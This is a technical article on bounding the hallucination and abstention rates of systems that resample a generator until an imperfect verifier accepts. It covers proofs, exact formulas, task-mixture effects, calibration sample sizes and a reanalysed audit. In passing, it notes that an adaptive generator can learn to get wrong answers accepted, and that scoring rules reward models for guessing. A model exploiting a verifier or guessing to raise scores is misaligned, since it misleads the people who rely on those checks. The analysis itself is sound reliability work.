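# Certifying hallucination and abstention rates of generators paired with imperfect verifiers

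## What a generator–verifier system does and which rates are certified

In a generator–verifier system, a generator proposes candidate answers and a verifier accepts or rejects each one. The generator can be a language model, a robot's planner or any other search procedure. The system returns the first candidate that the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts none within a fixed number of attempts, the system abstains, meaning it returns no answer. Coding assistants that rewrite a program until it passes its tests work this way, and so do robot planners that try a plan in simulation before moving an arm.

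Few verifiers are perfect. If a verifier accepts a wrong candidate, the system returns a wrong answer, called a hallucination. If it rejects too many good candidates, the system abstains and returns no answer. A certificate is an upper bound on the rate of one of these failures. It comes either from a proof under stated assumptions or from statistics on a sample of candidates already labeled correct or incorrect.

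### The loop and its verifiers

Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the procedure down in a general form, with robots in mind:

1. The generator draws a candidate from its current distribution over possible answers.
2. The verifier examines the candidate and accepts or rejects it.
3. If it accepts, the system returns that candidate and stops.
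4. If it rejects, a new round begins. The generator may draw from the same distribution again, or it may use the earlier verdicts to change the distribution.
5. After q rounds without an acceptance, the system abstains.

A round is one proposal and its verdict, and the budget q is the maximum number of rounds. The verifier judges each candidate on its own. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, distinguish this from ranking, which scores a batch of candidates and picks the best, because researchers sometimes call rankers verifiers too. A plain ranker always returns its top candidate, so it never abstains.

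The system can try again if the verifier rejects a valid candidate, though this uses up a round. But when the verifier accepts a wrong candidate, the run ends and the error can't be corrected.

In programming, the verifier is commonly a set of unit tests, which run the candidate program on a list of inputs and accept it if every output is as expected. The tests miss any bug that none of the inputs triggers. To measure how often this happens, Stroebl and colleagues had models write at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems. They then ran the programs that passed its tests against HumanEval+, which adds hidden tests for the same problems. They assumed that a program is correct if and only if it passes the longer suite. If that suite also misses bugs, the original tests accept even more incorrect programs than the results suggest.

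For tasks with nothing to execute, a second language model can act as judge by reading the question and the candidate answer and giving a verdict. Researchers have used such judges for question answering, mathematics and planning. Their weakness is that a wrong answer can read exactly like a right one.

A robot's plan is a sequence of actions, and Soh and Lim count it as valid if every action respects the physical constraints and the last state lies in the goal set. A simulator can run the plan and check both conditions, but only in a model of the room. If the modelled friction is slightly off, a grasp that holds in simulation may slip on the real table.

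A proof checker accepts only correct proofs, so a system built on one sometimes abstains but never hallucinates. Of the twenty papers surveyed by Stroebl and colleagues, eight use a proof checker, all of them in mathematics. The other twelve use verifiers that can accept a wrong answer.

### Valid mass and the verifier's error rates

A candidate is valid if it is correct by the ground truth, which the verifier only approximates. A certificate depends on how that ground truth is defined, and defining it for free text takes some thought. Lee, Kim and colleagues point out in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024) that requiring an exact match with a reference answer counts every correct paraphrase as an error. They call a generated answer correct if the reference answer follows logically from it.

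The valid mass, ρ, is the probability that a fresh candidate is valid. It depends on both the generator and the task, and it can be small even for a good generator. Soh and Lim show that if each step of a T-step plan has a chance of at most γ of making progress, the whole plan is valid with probability at most γ^T. With γ = 0.9 and twenty steps, this bound is about 12%. If the generator changes from round to round, ρ_j is the valid mass in round j, given that the system reaches that round.

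Two numbers describe the verifier. The false-positive rate, ε_fp, is the probability that it accepts a candidate, given that the candidate is wrong. The false-negative rate, ε_fn, is the probability that it rejects a candidate, given that the candidate is valid. The true-acceptance rate c = 1 − ε_fn is often more convenient in formulas.

These definitions can be read in two ways. Soh and Lim use the stronger reading, in which the verifier accepts any given wrong candidate with probability at most ε_fp, regardless of what has happened so far. A deterministic test suite that accepts a wrong program once will accept it every time, so it cannot satisfy this bound with any ε_fp below 1. For such a verifier, ε_fp makes sense only as an average over the wrong candidates that the generator tends to propose, so it may change if the generator does.

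### The rates of the whole system

Three outcomes are possible when a run ends, and their probabilities sum to 1:

- The hallucination rate, H, is the probability that the system returns an answer and the answer is wrong.
- The abstention rate, A, is the probability that it returns no answer.
- The remainder, S = 1 − A − H, is the probability that it returns a valid answer.

Soh and Lim call a system (α, β)-reliable on a task if H is at most α and A is at most β. S is then at least 1 − α − β, so a (0.01, 0.2)-reliable system returns a valid answer at least 79% of the time.

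Take a single round with ρ = 0.3, c = 0.9 and ε_fp = 0.02, and imagine running it 1,000 times. The expected counts are:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate is valid | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Candidate is wrong | 14 | 686 | 700 |
| Total | 284 | 716 | 1,000 |

The rates are S = ρc = 27%, H = (1 − ρ)ε_fp = 1.4%, and A = 71.6%, which covers everything in the second column. Most of the abstentions are correct, since the generator had proposed something wrong. The verifier rejected a valid candidate in only 30 of the 716.

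The user, however, sees only the 284 answers the system returns, of which 14 (4.9%) are wrong. This share is the error among answers, H / (1 − A).

The same table yields 2%, 1.4% and 4.9%, and people tend to call any of them "the false-positive rate" or "the hallucination rate". Each rate divides the same 14 runs by a different total: 700 wrong candidates for ε_fp, all 1,000 runs for H, and 284 returned answers for the error among answers. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer they have just received needs the error among answers. An operator who expects a million tasks and wants to know how many wrong answers the system will return needs H.

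The three rates can differ widely. If the verifier stays the same but the generator gets a harder task, with ρ = 0.01, H rises only slightly, to 1.98%, because it can't exceed ε_fp in a single round. But the system now returns a valid answer only 0.9% of the time, and the error rate among its answers jumps to 69%, even though the verifier still rejects 98% of wrong candidates.

Allowing a second, independent round in the original example raises H from 1.4% to 2.4% and lowers A to 51%. But the error among answers stays at 4.9%, because each round adds wrong and valid answers in the same proportion.

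Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce false positives at higher rates than stronger ones. For that comparison, they plot the accuracy of programs that have passed the tests, which is one minus the error among answers. A weaker model has a lower ρ, which alone would raise its error among answers even if the tests let through the same fraction of its wrong programs. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models also write fragile code that passes limited tests. They may well be right, but the plotted quantity cannot separate the two effects.

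### Why H needs A beside it

A system that always abstains has H = 0 and A = 1, so it is useless. Under Soh and Lim's definition, it is (0, 1)-reliable, which guarantees only that it gives valid answers with probability at least zero. A bound on H is therefore meaningful only alongside a bound on A.

Less extreme versions of the trick are harder to spot. Suppose the one-round system above withholds half of its answers at random. H drops from 1.4% to 0.7%, but only because A rises to 85.8%. The system is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the error among answers is still 4.9%. Reporting the error among answers instead of H does not solve the problem, because a system can lower that figure by answering only the easiest questions.

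Benchmarks have often had the opposite flaw. If a test counts only correct answers, an abstention and a wrong answer both score zero, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that does not know somebody's birthday but has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point by guessing a random date.

The same post has figures for two models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. No verifier is involved, but the bookkeeping carries over:

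| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (S) | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answers (H) | 26% | 75% |
| Abstentions (A) | 52% | 1% |
| Error among answers | 54% | 76% |

The last row is calculated from the rows above it. OpenAI draws the contrast that o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the newer model, but its H is nearly three times as high. The newer model's error among answers is still above 50%, however, and much of the fall in H came from answering about half as many questions.

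### One task or a population of tasks

So far, H and A have been rates for one task run many times. The task is fixed, and the probability is taken over the generator's sampling and the verifier's verdicts. Soh and Lim define the two rates this way, and their guarantee applies to a single task instance.

Lee and colleagues instead use a generator that always picks the most likely next token, so it gives the same answer to a question every time, and that answer is either right or wrong. The probability in their guarantee therefore comes from which question is drawn. They bound the error rate among answers, called the false discovery rate, over questions drawn independently from one population. They set the rule for abstaining using a calibration set, a sample of questions and answers with known correctness. An unlucky sample could yield a bad rule, so the guarantee holds with probability at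 least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, where δ is a small number the user picks in advance.

Mixing two tasks from the earlier examples shows how much the distinction matters. Half the tasks are easy, with ρ = 0.9, and half are hard, with ρ = 0.01. The verifier is the same as before and there is one round. Across the mixture, H is 1.1% and the error among answers is 2.6%, so a certificate of "at most 3% error among answers" would be true. But the error among answers is 0.25% on the easy tasks and 69% on the hard ones. The average is low because the hard tasks rarely produce an answer and so contribute few of the answers being averaged. The certificate gives no protection to a user who brings only hard tasks, and its wording doesn't indicate this.

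A guarantee that holds for every task also holds for any mixture of tasks. The converse is false, as the example shows. The single-task guarantee is therefore more desirable, but it requires knowing the verifier's error rates, and something about ρ, for that specific task. A population guarantee requires only a representative sample, though it stops applying when the population changes. This lighter requirement is probably why most of the statistical work is on population guarantees.

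### Where the ideas come from

An early treatment of abstention came from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, minimised the error rate (here H) for a given rejection rate (here A). With A fixed, the error rate among answers falls whenever H does, so Chow did not need to distinguish between them.

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the wider field to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. Chow's later analysis gave a general relation between errors and rejections, but it assumed complete knowledge of the class probabilities, which are usually unknown in practice (*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option*, 2010). Much of the work since then addresses this problem, often by setting a threshold on some measure of the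 model's confidence.

In this literature, also called selective prediction, the standard measures are coverage, the proportion of cases in which the model makes a prediction (1 − A), and accuracy on those cases. Hendrickx and colleagues observe that a model is inadequate in practice if it answers nearly everything but does so badly, or if it answers well but almost never. They also describe a "dependent rejector", which, much like a verifier, uses the predictor's output to determine whether to release it. In the classical setting, however, the model makes only one prediction per input, and a rejection is final. Other researchers extended this single-attempt scheme to text generation, and Lee and colleagues later showed how to bound the error among answers in that setting, using entailment instead of exact agreement to test correctness.

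The repeated attempts come from work on language models, where researchers sample candidates until one passes a check. Much of the enthusiasm for this method came from a 2024 finding by Brown and colleagues that the fraction of tasks with at least one correct sample grows predictably as the number of samples increases over several orders of magnitude. Stroebl and colleagues wrote their paper largely to object that a correct sample helps only if the verifier can identify it.

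In 2026, Soh and Lim combined the two lines of work in a single lemma. It bounds the hallucination rate H by q·ε_fp and the abstention rate A by the product of the factors (1 − cρ_j) over the q rounds. Each extra round loosens the first bound and, if cρ_j > 0 for that round, tightens the second.

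## Bounding the two rates from the verifier's errors

Soh and Lim's bounds on H and A, Lemma 18 in their paper, cover any generator–verifier loop with a budget of q rounds, including one whose generator changes its distribution after each rejection. Let r_j be the probability that the system reaches round j, so r_1 = 1. The lemma has two parts:

H ≤ ε_fp · Σ r_j(1 − ρ_j) ≤ q·ε_fp

A ≤ (1 − cρ_1)(1 − cρ_2) ⋯ (1 − cρ_q)

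The sum runs over rounds 1 to q. (One sentence of the paper defines c as 1 − ε_fp. This is a misprint, since the lemma and its proof both use 1 − ε_fn.)

### The assumption behind the lemma

The lemma relies on the stronger reading of the error rates, in which ε_fp and c hold for every history and every candidate. The lemma places no restriction on the generator.

A low average error rate does not satisfy this assumption. Suppose a test suite always rejects 98% of the wrong programs that a generator writes and always accepts the other 2%. The generator has ρ = 0.3 and the suite has c = 0.9. After one rejection, the generator changes its style, and the suite accepts every wrong program it writes from then on. The first round returns a wrong answer with probability 0.7 × 0.02 = 1.4%. The system reaches the second round with probability 71.6% and then returns a wrong answer with probability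 70%, so H is about 52% after two rounds. Putting the average rate of 2% into the lemma would give a bound of 4%. The assumption holds for this suite only if ε_fp = 1, which makes the bound useless.

*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) also warns, in general terms, that a verifier can do well on isolated queries yet accept more and more wrong answers once a generator learns from its verdicts.

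Testing each candidate on new random inputs can help. Suppose the verifier uses 40 such inputs per candidate, and every wrong program fails on at least 10% of possible inputs. A wrong program then passes with probability at most 0.9^40, or about 1.5%, whatever happened in earlier rounds. This bound doesn't hold for wrong programs that fail on less than 10% of inputs, such as those with bugs only in rare edge cases.

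### Proof of the hallucination bound

1. Let F_j be the event that the system reaches round j, the generator proposes a wrong candidate and the verifier accepts it. The first acceptance ends the run, so at most one of these events can occur, and the system returns a wrong answer exactly when one does. Hence H = Pr[F_1] + … + Pr[F_q].
2. Fix a history that leads to round j. It determines the distribution from which the generator draws next. Let v be the probability that this draw is valid. The draw is wrong with probability 1 − v, and the verifier accepts any given wrong candidate with probability at most ε_fp. Given this history, then, F_j has probability at most ε_fp(1 − v).
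3. Average over all the histories that reach round j. The average of v is ρ_j by definition, so Pr[F_j] ≤ ε_fp·r_j(1 − ρ_j).
4. Add up the rounds to get the first inequality. Since r_j and 1 − ρ_j are at most 1, each of the q terms is at most ε_fp, which gives q·ε_fp.

Step 2 uses the assumption. The proof would also work if the verifier accepted, on average, at most a fraction ε_fp of the wrong candidates in each round. But for an adaptive generator, this average depends on how the generator responds to rejections, so measuring it on first-round candidates does not show that the bound holds in later rounds.

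The bound q·ε_fp is attractive for a certificate because it requires no knowledge of the generator or the task, but it is loose. Soh and Lim tighten it to q·ε_fp(1 − ρ) for a generator whose distribution stays fixed, because only wrong candidates can lead to wrong answers.

### Proof of the abstention bound

1. The system abstains if all q verdicts are rejections. Write r_{q+1} for the probability of this, so A = r_{q+1}.
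2. By the same averaging over histories, the probability that the system reaches round j and accepts a valid candidate there is at least r_j·cρ_j.
3. Such an acceptance ends the run, so r_{j+1} ≤ r_j − r_j·cρ_j = r_j(1 − cρ_j).
4. Start from r_1 = 1 and apply step 3 once for each round. The result is the product in the lemma.

Because 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), the product is at most exp(−c(ρ_1 + … + ρ_q)). The total valid mass over all rounds is therefore enough to bound abstention. With c = 0.9, a total of 3.33 guarantees A ≤ 5%, however it is divided among the rounds.

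Step 3 leaves out the runs that end because the verifier accepts a wrong candidate. The abstention bound is therefore closest to the truth when false acceptances are rare. The bound q·ε_fp, by contrast, is close only when the system nearly always goes on to the last round. For a system that usually finds a valid answer early, the two halves of the proof combine into something better. Step 3 caps r_j, and this cap can go into the hallucination sum. If the valid mass is at least ρ in every round, the result is

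H ≤ [ε_fp(1 − ρ) / cρ] · (1 − (1 − cρ)^q)

This bound levels off as q grows. With ρ = 0.3, c = 0.9 and ε_fp = 0.02, it stays below 5.2% for any number of rounds, whereas q·ε_fp exceeds 100% after 50 rounds. However, a certificate based on this bound needs a proven lower bound on ρ.

### Exact rates for independent candidates on one task

If the generator draws a fresh candidate from the same distribution in every round, so that candidates and their verdicts are independent across rounds given the task, both rates have exact formulas. These formulas do not need the assumption about every individual candidate. ε_fp can be the verifier's average false-positive rate over the wrong candidates this generator proposes on this task, so a deterministic test suite qualifies as a verifier.

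In each round, as before, the verifier accepts a valid candidate with probability cρ and a wrong one with probability ε_fp(1 − ρ), so the total acceptance probability is s = cρ + ε_fp(1 − ρ).

The system abstains after q rejections in a row, so

A = (1 − s)^q

It returns a wrong answer in round j if there were j − 1 rejections and then a false acceptance, which has probability (1 − s)^(j−1)·ε_fp(1 − ρ). Summing this geometric series over the q rounds gives

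H = [ε_fp(1 − ρ) / s] · (1 − (1 − s)^q)

and the same sum for valid candidates gives

S = [cρ / s] · (1 − (1 − s)^q)

The table compares these rates with the lemma's bounds for the earlier verifier (c = 0.9, ε_fp = 0.02) on an easy task (ρ = 0.3) and a hard one (ρ = 0.01).

| Task and budget | H | Bound q·ε_fp | A | Bound (1 − cρ)^q | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, q = 10 | 4.8% | 20% | 3.5% | 4.3% | 91.7% |
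| Easy, q = 100 | 4.9% | over 100% | about 0 | about 0 | 95.1% |
| Hard, q = 10 | 17.4% | 20% | 74.7% | 91.4% | 7.9% |
| Hard, q = 100 | 65.0% | over 100% | 5.4% | 40.5% | 29.6% |

On the easy task, H has almost reached its maximum after ten rounds, and further rounds only turn the last few abstentions into answers. On the hard task, the system rejects nearly everything at first, so H grows by almost 2 percentage points a round, close to the rate in the bound q·ε_fp.

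The last row shows that a low abstention rate can be misleading. The system abstains on only 5% of runs, but mainly because 65% of them end in a wrong answer. The lemma's abstention bound is much higher, at 40.5%, because it leaves out the reduction in abstention that comes from wrong answers.

### The ceiling on valid output

As q grows, (1 − s)^q goes to zero and S approaches cρ/s, the share of accepted candidates that are valid. More rounds cannot raise S above this limit, which is 95.1% for the easy task and 31.3% for the hard task.

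*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the same formula for a system that draws all q candidates at once and returns a random one of those the verifier accepts. If each candidate is given an independent, uniformly random arrival time between 0 and 1, picking uniformly among the accepted candidates is equivalent to picking the one that arrives first. A candidate arriving at time u is returned and valid if it is accepted and valid, with probability cρ, and none of the other q − 1 candidates is both accepted and earlier, with probability (1 − su)^(q−1). Integrating q·cρ(1 − su)^(q−1) over u from 0 to 1 gives S as above. The parallel system therefore has the same rates as one that stops at the first acceptance, but it generates more candidates on average.

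It is easier to see what sets the ceiling by writing it as odds:

valid : wrong among answers = [ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [c / ε_fp]

The verifier multiplies the generator's odds of being correct by c/ε_fp, which is 45 here. This raises the odds from 3:7 to about 19:1 on the easy task, but only from 1:99 to 45:99 on the hard task, which is still worse than even. Reducing the error rate among answers on the hard task to 5% with the same c would require an ε_fp below 0.05%, about forty times lower than the current value.

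These odds do not depend on the number of rounds, so the error rate among answers on a single task stays at 4.9% for the easy task and 69% for the hard one.

Stroebl and colleagues conclude from the ceiling that a weak model cannot match a strong model by resampling, even with unlimited compute, if the weak model's accuracy among programs that pass the tests is lower than the strong model's accuracy on a single attempt. In their experiments on HumanEval+, this was true of several models compared with GPT-4o.

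The formula also forecasts reasonably well. Iyengar took a version that allows for varying difficulty, fitted it to 32 samples per task from a set of mathematics problems and a set of competitive-programming problems, and predicted the rate of valid answers for budgets of up to 8,192 samples. The average error was 1.9 percentage points. A power law fitted to the same samples missed by 7.6 points because it kept predicting growth after the real curve had flattened. However, the verifier in that test was simulated under the model's own assumptions. With real test suites on the programming problems, the formula's advantage was much smaller, with an error of 2.1 points against the power law's 2.8.

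The weak point is the assumption that candidates for the same task are independent. This holds when the system sends the same prompt each time and samples afresh, but not if the generator's input includes its earlier attempts or the system discards duplicates before checking them. Iyengar acknowledges that the formula does not model such dependence, and expects any resulting bias to be worst at large budgets.

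### Running time and chains of steps

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) independently derives the error among answers for a loop with no limit on rounds. It also finds that such a loop takes 1/s attempts on average, which is 3.5 for the easy task and 35 for the hard one, where most of the extra work ends in a wrong answer. In this derivation, the error depends only on the probability that one attempt yields an accepted valid candidate and the probability that it yields an accepted wrong one. The formula therefore applies however the verifier reaches its verdict within an attempt, even if it combines several checks that tend to err together.

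They are mainly interested in agents that work through a chain of dependent steps, each with its own loop. If the fraction e of accepted steps that are wrong is the same at every step, a chain of n steps contains an error with probability 1 − (1 − e)^n. At the easy task's rate of 4.9%, 55% of 16-step chains would contain an error. Zhao and colleagues measured the same step error rate, by coincidence, when they had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, do 16-step chains of modular arithmetic without checks or repeated sampling. The formula predicted that 44.8% of the chains would succeed, and 51 out of 100 did.

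They also found that the error rate varied sharply between points in a chain, so a single pooled rate did not describe the individual samples. A rate pooled over a population of tasks has the same problem.

### Why later answers are worse

Suppose half of a system's tasks are like the easy one and half are like the hard one, and the system does not know which is which. After each rejection, the current task is more likely to be hard, because most easy tasks have already produced an answer and left the loop.

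| Round | Share of remaining runs that are on hard tasks | Share of this round's answers from hard tasks | Error among this round's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% | 11% |
| 5 | 77% | 26% | 21% |
| 10 | 94% | 61% | 44% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 97% | 67% |

An answer that arrives in round 20 is probably wrong because nearly all the tasks that last that long are hard, even though neither the generator nor the verifier has changed.

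Counting all the answers returned so far, the error among answers rises too:

| Budget | H | A | S | Error among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 1.7% | 84.4% | 14.0% | 11% |
| q = 10 | 11.1% | 39.1% | 49.8% | 18% |
| q = 100 | 35.0% | 2.7% | 62.3% | 36% |

Rates measured on one candidate per task can therefore greatly overstate the system's ceiling. An operator who draws one candidate per task and checks the accepted ones will find that 89% are valid. But with unlimited rounds every task eventually produces an answer, so the system's ceiling is the average of the two tasks' own ceilings, which is 63%.

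Stroebl and colleagues observed this rise on HumanEval, where the share of false positives among the programs that models returned went up with the number of attempts. This surprised them at first because each attempt is independent of the last. They traced it to task difficulty, which was strongly bimodal. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and false positives were more likely on the tasks that remained.

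In an appendix they model this with two types of task, using values observed for Llama 3.1 8B. On 58% of tasks the model writes a correct program 87% of the time, and on the other 42% it does so 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. With these values, the formulas above imply that the error rate among answers rises from 16% with one attempt to 28% with ten.

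The increase was steep for some models, such as Llama 3.1 70B, and gradual for the Code Llama and Command families. Stroebl and colleagues could not find an intuitive reason, but the exact formulas suggest a possible one. The rise lasts about 1/s rounds, the time the hard tasks take to produce answers, which is longer for a model whose programs seldom pass. Nobody seems to have tested this.

The effect also matters when developers use a verifier to select training data. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of training models on mathematics problems, notes that the chance that a verified solution is wrong does not formally depend on the number of samples. Drawing many samples still adds wrong solutions to the training set, because it brings in problems for which the model's solutions almost never pass the verifier.

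### What population averages can certify

An operator usually knows averages over many tasks and not the valid mass of each one. Averages are enough for a bound on H. Let w be the probability that a fresh candidate for a randomly chosen task is both wrong and accepted. If candidates are independent given the task, then

H ≤ q·w

Suppose the generator draws all q candidates in advance and the verifier judges each one. The system can return a wrong answer only if at least one candidate is both wrong and accepted. Each candidate has probability w of being both, so by the union bound the system returns a wrong answer with probability at most qw. This argument fails for an adaptive generator because its later candidates depend on earlier verdicts, so their probability of being wrong and accepted may differ from w.

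For the mix of easy and hard tasks, w is 1.69%, so the bound at q = 10 is 16.9%. The true H is 11.1%. The bound q·ε_fp is slightly looser, at 20%.

The main advantage of q·w is that it remains valid when the verifier has blind spots. Suppose the tests for 2% of tasks accept every wrong program, while the tests for all other tasks accept none. Let ρ = 0.3 and c = 0.9 throughout. The lemma requires ε_fp = 1, so it gives no protection. But w is only 0.02 × 0.7 = 1.4%, so H is at most 14% after ten rounds. The true value is about 1.4%, because a task with sound tests cannot produce a wrong answer in any round.

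Real test suites can look somewhat like this. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs against the public tests of CodeContests, a competitive-programming dataset, and found a false-positive rate of zero on most tasks but a long tail of tasks with higher rates. Here too, the average H can be low even when many answers on the tasks in the tail are wrong. In the example above, 72% of the answers are wrong on the 2% of tasks with poor tests.

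The same product, q·w, limits how many valid answers the system loses to false acceptances. On the same candidates, an ideal verifier that treats valid candidates as the real one does, but never accepts a wrong one, would return the same result unless the real verifier accepts a wrong candidate. Iyengar shows that the rate of valid answers therefore falls by at most q·w. In the mix at q = 10, the system would give valid answers on 52.2% of runs with the ideal verifier and does so on 49.8% with the real one.

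Abstention is harder to bound, and using the average acceptance probability always understates it when acceptance differs between tasks. The average in the mix is 15.6%. Putting this into the exact formula gives A = (1 − 0.156)^10, or 18%, but the true figure is 39%. The gap arises because (1 − s)^q is convex in s, and by Jensen's inequality the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average.

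The lemma's abstention bound can be misused in the same way. The average valid mass in the mix is 0.155, and using it for all ten rounds gives a bound of 22%, well below the true abstention rate. The lemma requires each round's ρ_j, which falls below 3% by round 10 because almost all the remaining tasks are hard. An operator who knows the valid mass of each type of task can compute the bound separately for each type and average the results, which gives a correct bound of 48%.

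The error can be just as large on real tasks. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH benchmark problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would leave only 4% of them unsolved. The measured solve rates for the individual problems give 39%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. With a perfect verifier, the predicted abstention rate would be 4% and the actual rate 39%.

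The average acceptance probability, s̄, gives only a weak upper bound on abstention, A ≤ 1 − s̄, which is 84% in the mix. This bound equals the abstention rate after one round. It cannot be improved without further information, because the same average could come from a population in which the verifier accepts every candidate on some tasks and none on the rest. In that case, extra rounds would not reduce abstention. To certify a lower rate, the operator has to find out how much acceptance varies between tasks, which takes more than one candidate per task.

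## Measuring the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates

The bounds on H and A take ε_fp and c as given. In practice someone has to measure them on a calibration set, and the certificate has to allow for the uncertainty in that measurement. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the generator and the verifier as they will run in deployment, including the prompt, the sampling temperature and the test suite.
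2. Draw tasks at random from the population that the system will serve, and one candidate for each.
3. Find out whether each candidate is valid, by a method that does not use the verifier's verdict.
4. Run the verifier on every candidate. Count how many of the n₀ wrong candidates it accepts (k₀) and how many of the n₁ valid ones it rejects (k₁).
5. Estimate ε_fp as k₀/n₀ and ε_fn as k₁/n₁, and put an exact binomial bound on each.

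This gives average rates over first-round candidates. These rates are enough for the bound H ≤ q·ε_fp if candidates are independent given the task, but not if the generator is adaptive.

### How many labels a bound needs

The standard exact bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound, named after two statisticians. The upper bound on ε_fp is the largest value ε at which k₀ or fewer false acceptances among n₀ wrong candidates would still have probability δ. It is the solution of

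Σ C(n₀, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)^(n₀ − i) = δ, with i running from 0 to k₀

The bound holds with confidence at least 1 − δ at any sample size. The normal approximation fails in the case that matters most here, when the verifier accepts none of the wrong candidates. Its interval then has zero width, which would mean ε_fp is known to be zero.

With no false acceptances, the equation reduces to (1 − ε)^n₀ = δ. Suppose the budget is q = 10 and the target is H ≤ 5%. The simple bound q·ε_fp then needs ε_fp ≤ 0.5%, and at 95% confidence this takes ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 = 597.7, or 598 wrong candidates with none accepted. Each false acceptance raises the number:

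| False acceptances allowed | Wrong candidates needed | Chance of passing if ε_fp is really 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 55% |
| 1 | 947 | 76% |
| 2 | 1,258 | 87% |

The last column shows why it is worth planning to label more than the minimum: even a verifier with one-fifth of the allowed false-acceptance rate fails the 598-candidate test almost half the time. The operator also has to choose a row before looking at the results. Someone who labels 598 candidates, sees one false acceptance and continues to 947 has had two chances to pass, so the confidence is below 95%.

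These counts cover only wrong candidates. To find 598 wrong ones, the operator needs about 850 candidates when ρ = 0.3 and about 6,000 when ρ = 0.9, so testing the verifier takes more candidates when the generator is better.

The false-negative rate can be measured less precisely. The 850 candidates at ρ = 0.3 would include about 256 valid ones. If the verifier rejects 26 of them, the upper bound on ε_fn is about 14%, so c is at least 0.86. Using 0.86 instead of 0.9 raises the ten-round abstention bound on that task from 4.3% to 5.1%. For both bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs δ = 2.5%, which raises the required number of invalid candidates from 598 to 736.

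All of this assumes independent candidates, which is why step 2 takes one per task. Suppose, as before, that the tests for 2% of tasks accept every wrong program and the rest accept none. If an operator draws 100 wrong programs for each of six tasks, there is an 89% chance that none of the six has faulty tests. The operator would then see no false acceptances among 600 programs and certify ε_fp ≤ 0.5% when it is really 2%. With 598 wrong programs from 598 different tasks, the chance of seeing no false acceptances is below one in 100,000.

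### Labelling only the accepted answers

Labelling only the accepted candidates saves money and is enough for one purpose, which is to bound w, the probability that a fresh candidate is both wrong and accepted. The operator draws one fresh candidate for each of 598 random tasks, runs the verifier, and labels only the candidates it accepts. If none of these is wrong, w is at most 0.5% with 95% confidence, and H is at most 5% after ten rounds of independent candidates. At the acceptance rate of 28% in the earlier example (ρ = 0.3, c = 0.9, ε_fp = 0.02), this takes about 170 labels.

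It does not give ε_fp or ε_fn. In that example the verifier accepted 284 of 1,000 candidates, 14 of them wrong. Without labels on the 716 rejected candidates, ε_fp could be anywhere from 1.9% (if all of them were wrong) to 100% (if all were valid), and ε_fn could be anywhere from 0 to 73%. The ratio 14/284 is the error rate among accepted answers, not the false-positive rate.

### An audit that reported the wrong rate

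Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) made this mistake in an otherwise careful audit in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*. They built 4,707 false conjectures by deleting one hypothesis from true undergraduate theorems. For each conjecture, a language model wrote a short Python program that checks whether a proposed counterexample satisfies the remaining hypotheses and violates the conclusion. These programs also supply the training reward, so their error rates matter.

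One of the researchers judged 177 counterexamples proposed by trained models. The verifier had accepted 101, of which 99 were valid, and rejected 76, of which 74 were invalid. The paper gives 2/101, or 2.0%, as the "false-accept rate".

But 2/101 is the share of accepted counterexamples that are wrong, not ε_fp. The audit cannot supply ε_fp on its own, because the researchers chose how many accepted and rejected cases to examine. The missing number is the fraction a of all candidates that the verifier accepts. With it,

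ε_fp = a·(2/101) / [a·(2/101) + (1 − a)·(74/76)]

and a similar formula gives ε_fn. The same 177 judgments are compatible with very different verifiers:

| Share of candidates accepted | ε_fp | ε_fn |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 19% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 15% | 0.3% |

The trained models in the paper succeed on roughly a third to a half of the test conjectures, according to the verifier. At that success rate, ε_fp is between about 1% and 2%, so the published figure happens to be close to the true rate. For a generator whose counterexamples pass the verifier 90% of the time, the same audit counts would give an ε_fp of 15%.

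Sampling by verdict is often the best way to find enough false acceptances, provided that the operator records the acceptance rate and reweights as above. The headline accuracy of 97.7% (173 of 177) has the same defect as the 2% because it depends on the mix of accepted and rejected cases that the researchers chose.

The sample is also small. The 95% upper bound for 2 out of 101 is 6.1%. At a = 0.5, this makes ε_fp at most about 6%, so the bound on H after ten rounds is 60%, which is too loose to be useful. Zouak and colleagues acknowledge that 177 decisions bound the error rate only coarsely and that a single annotator made all the judgments.

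They traced none of the four disputed decisions to a faulty checking program. One of the two wrong rejections came from a misleading description of the expected format. In the other, the conjecture was still true without its missing hypothesis, and the model correctly declined to give a counterexample. Knowing the cause helps with repairs, but a certificate must count every wrong verdict, whichever part of the pipeline caused it.

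### Errors must come from the deployed generator

Wrong candidates are easy to make, for example by planting bugs in correct programs or reusing labelled failures from an older model. But a verifier may catch these errors and miss the ones the deployed generator makes.

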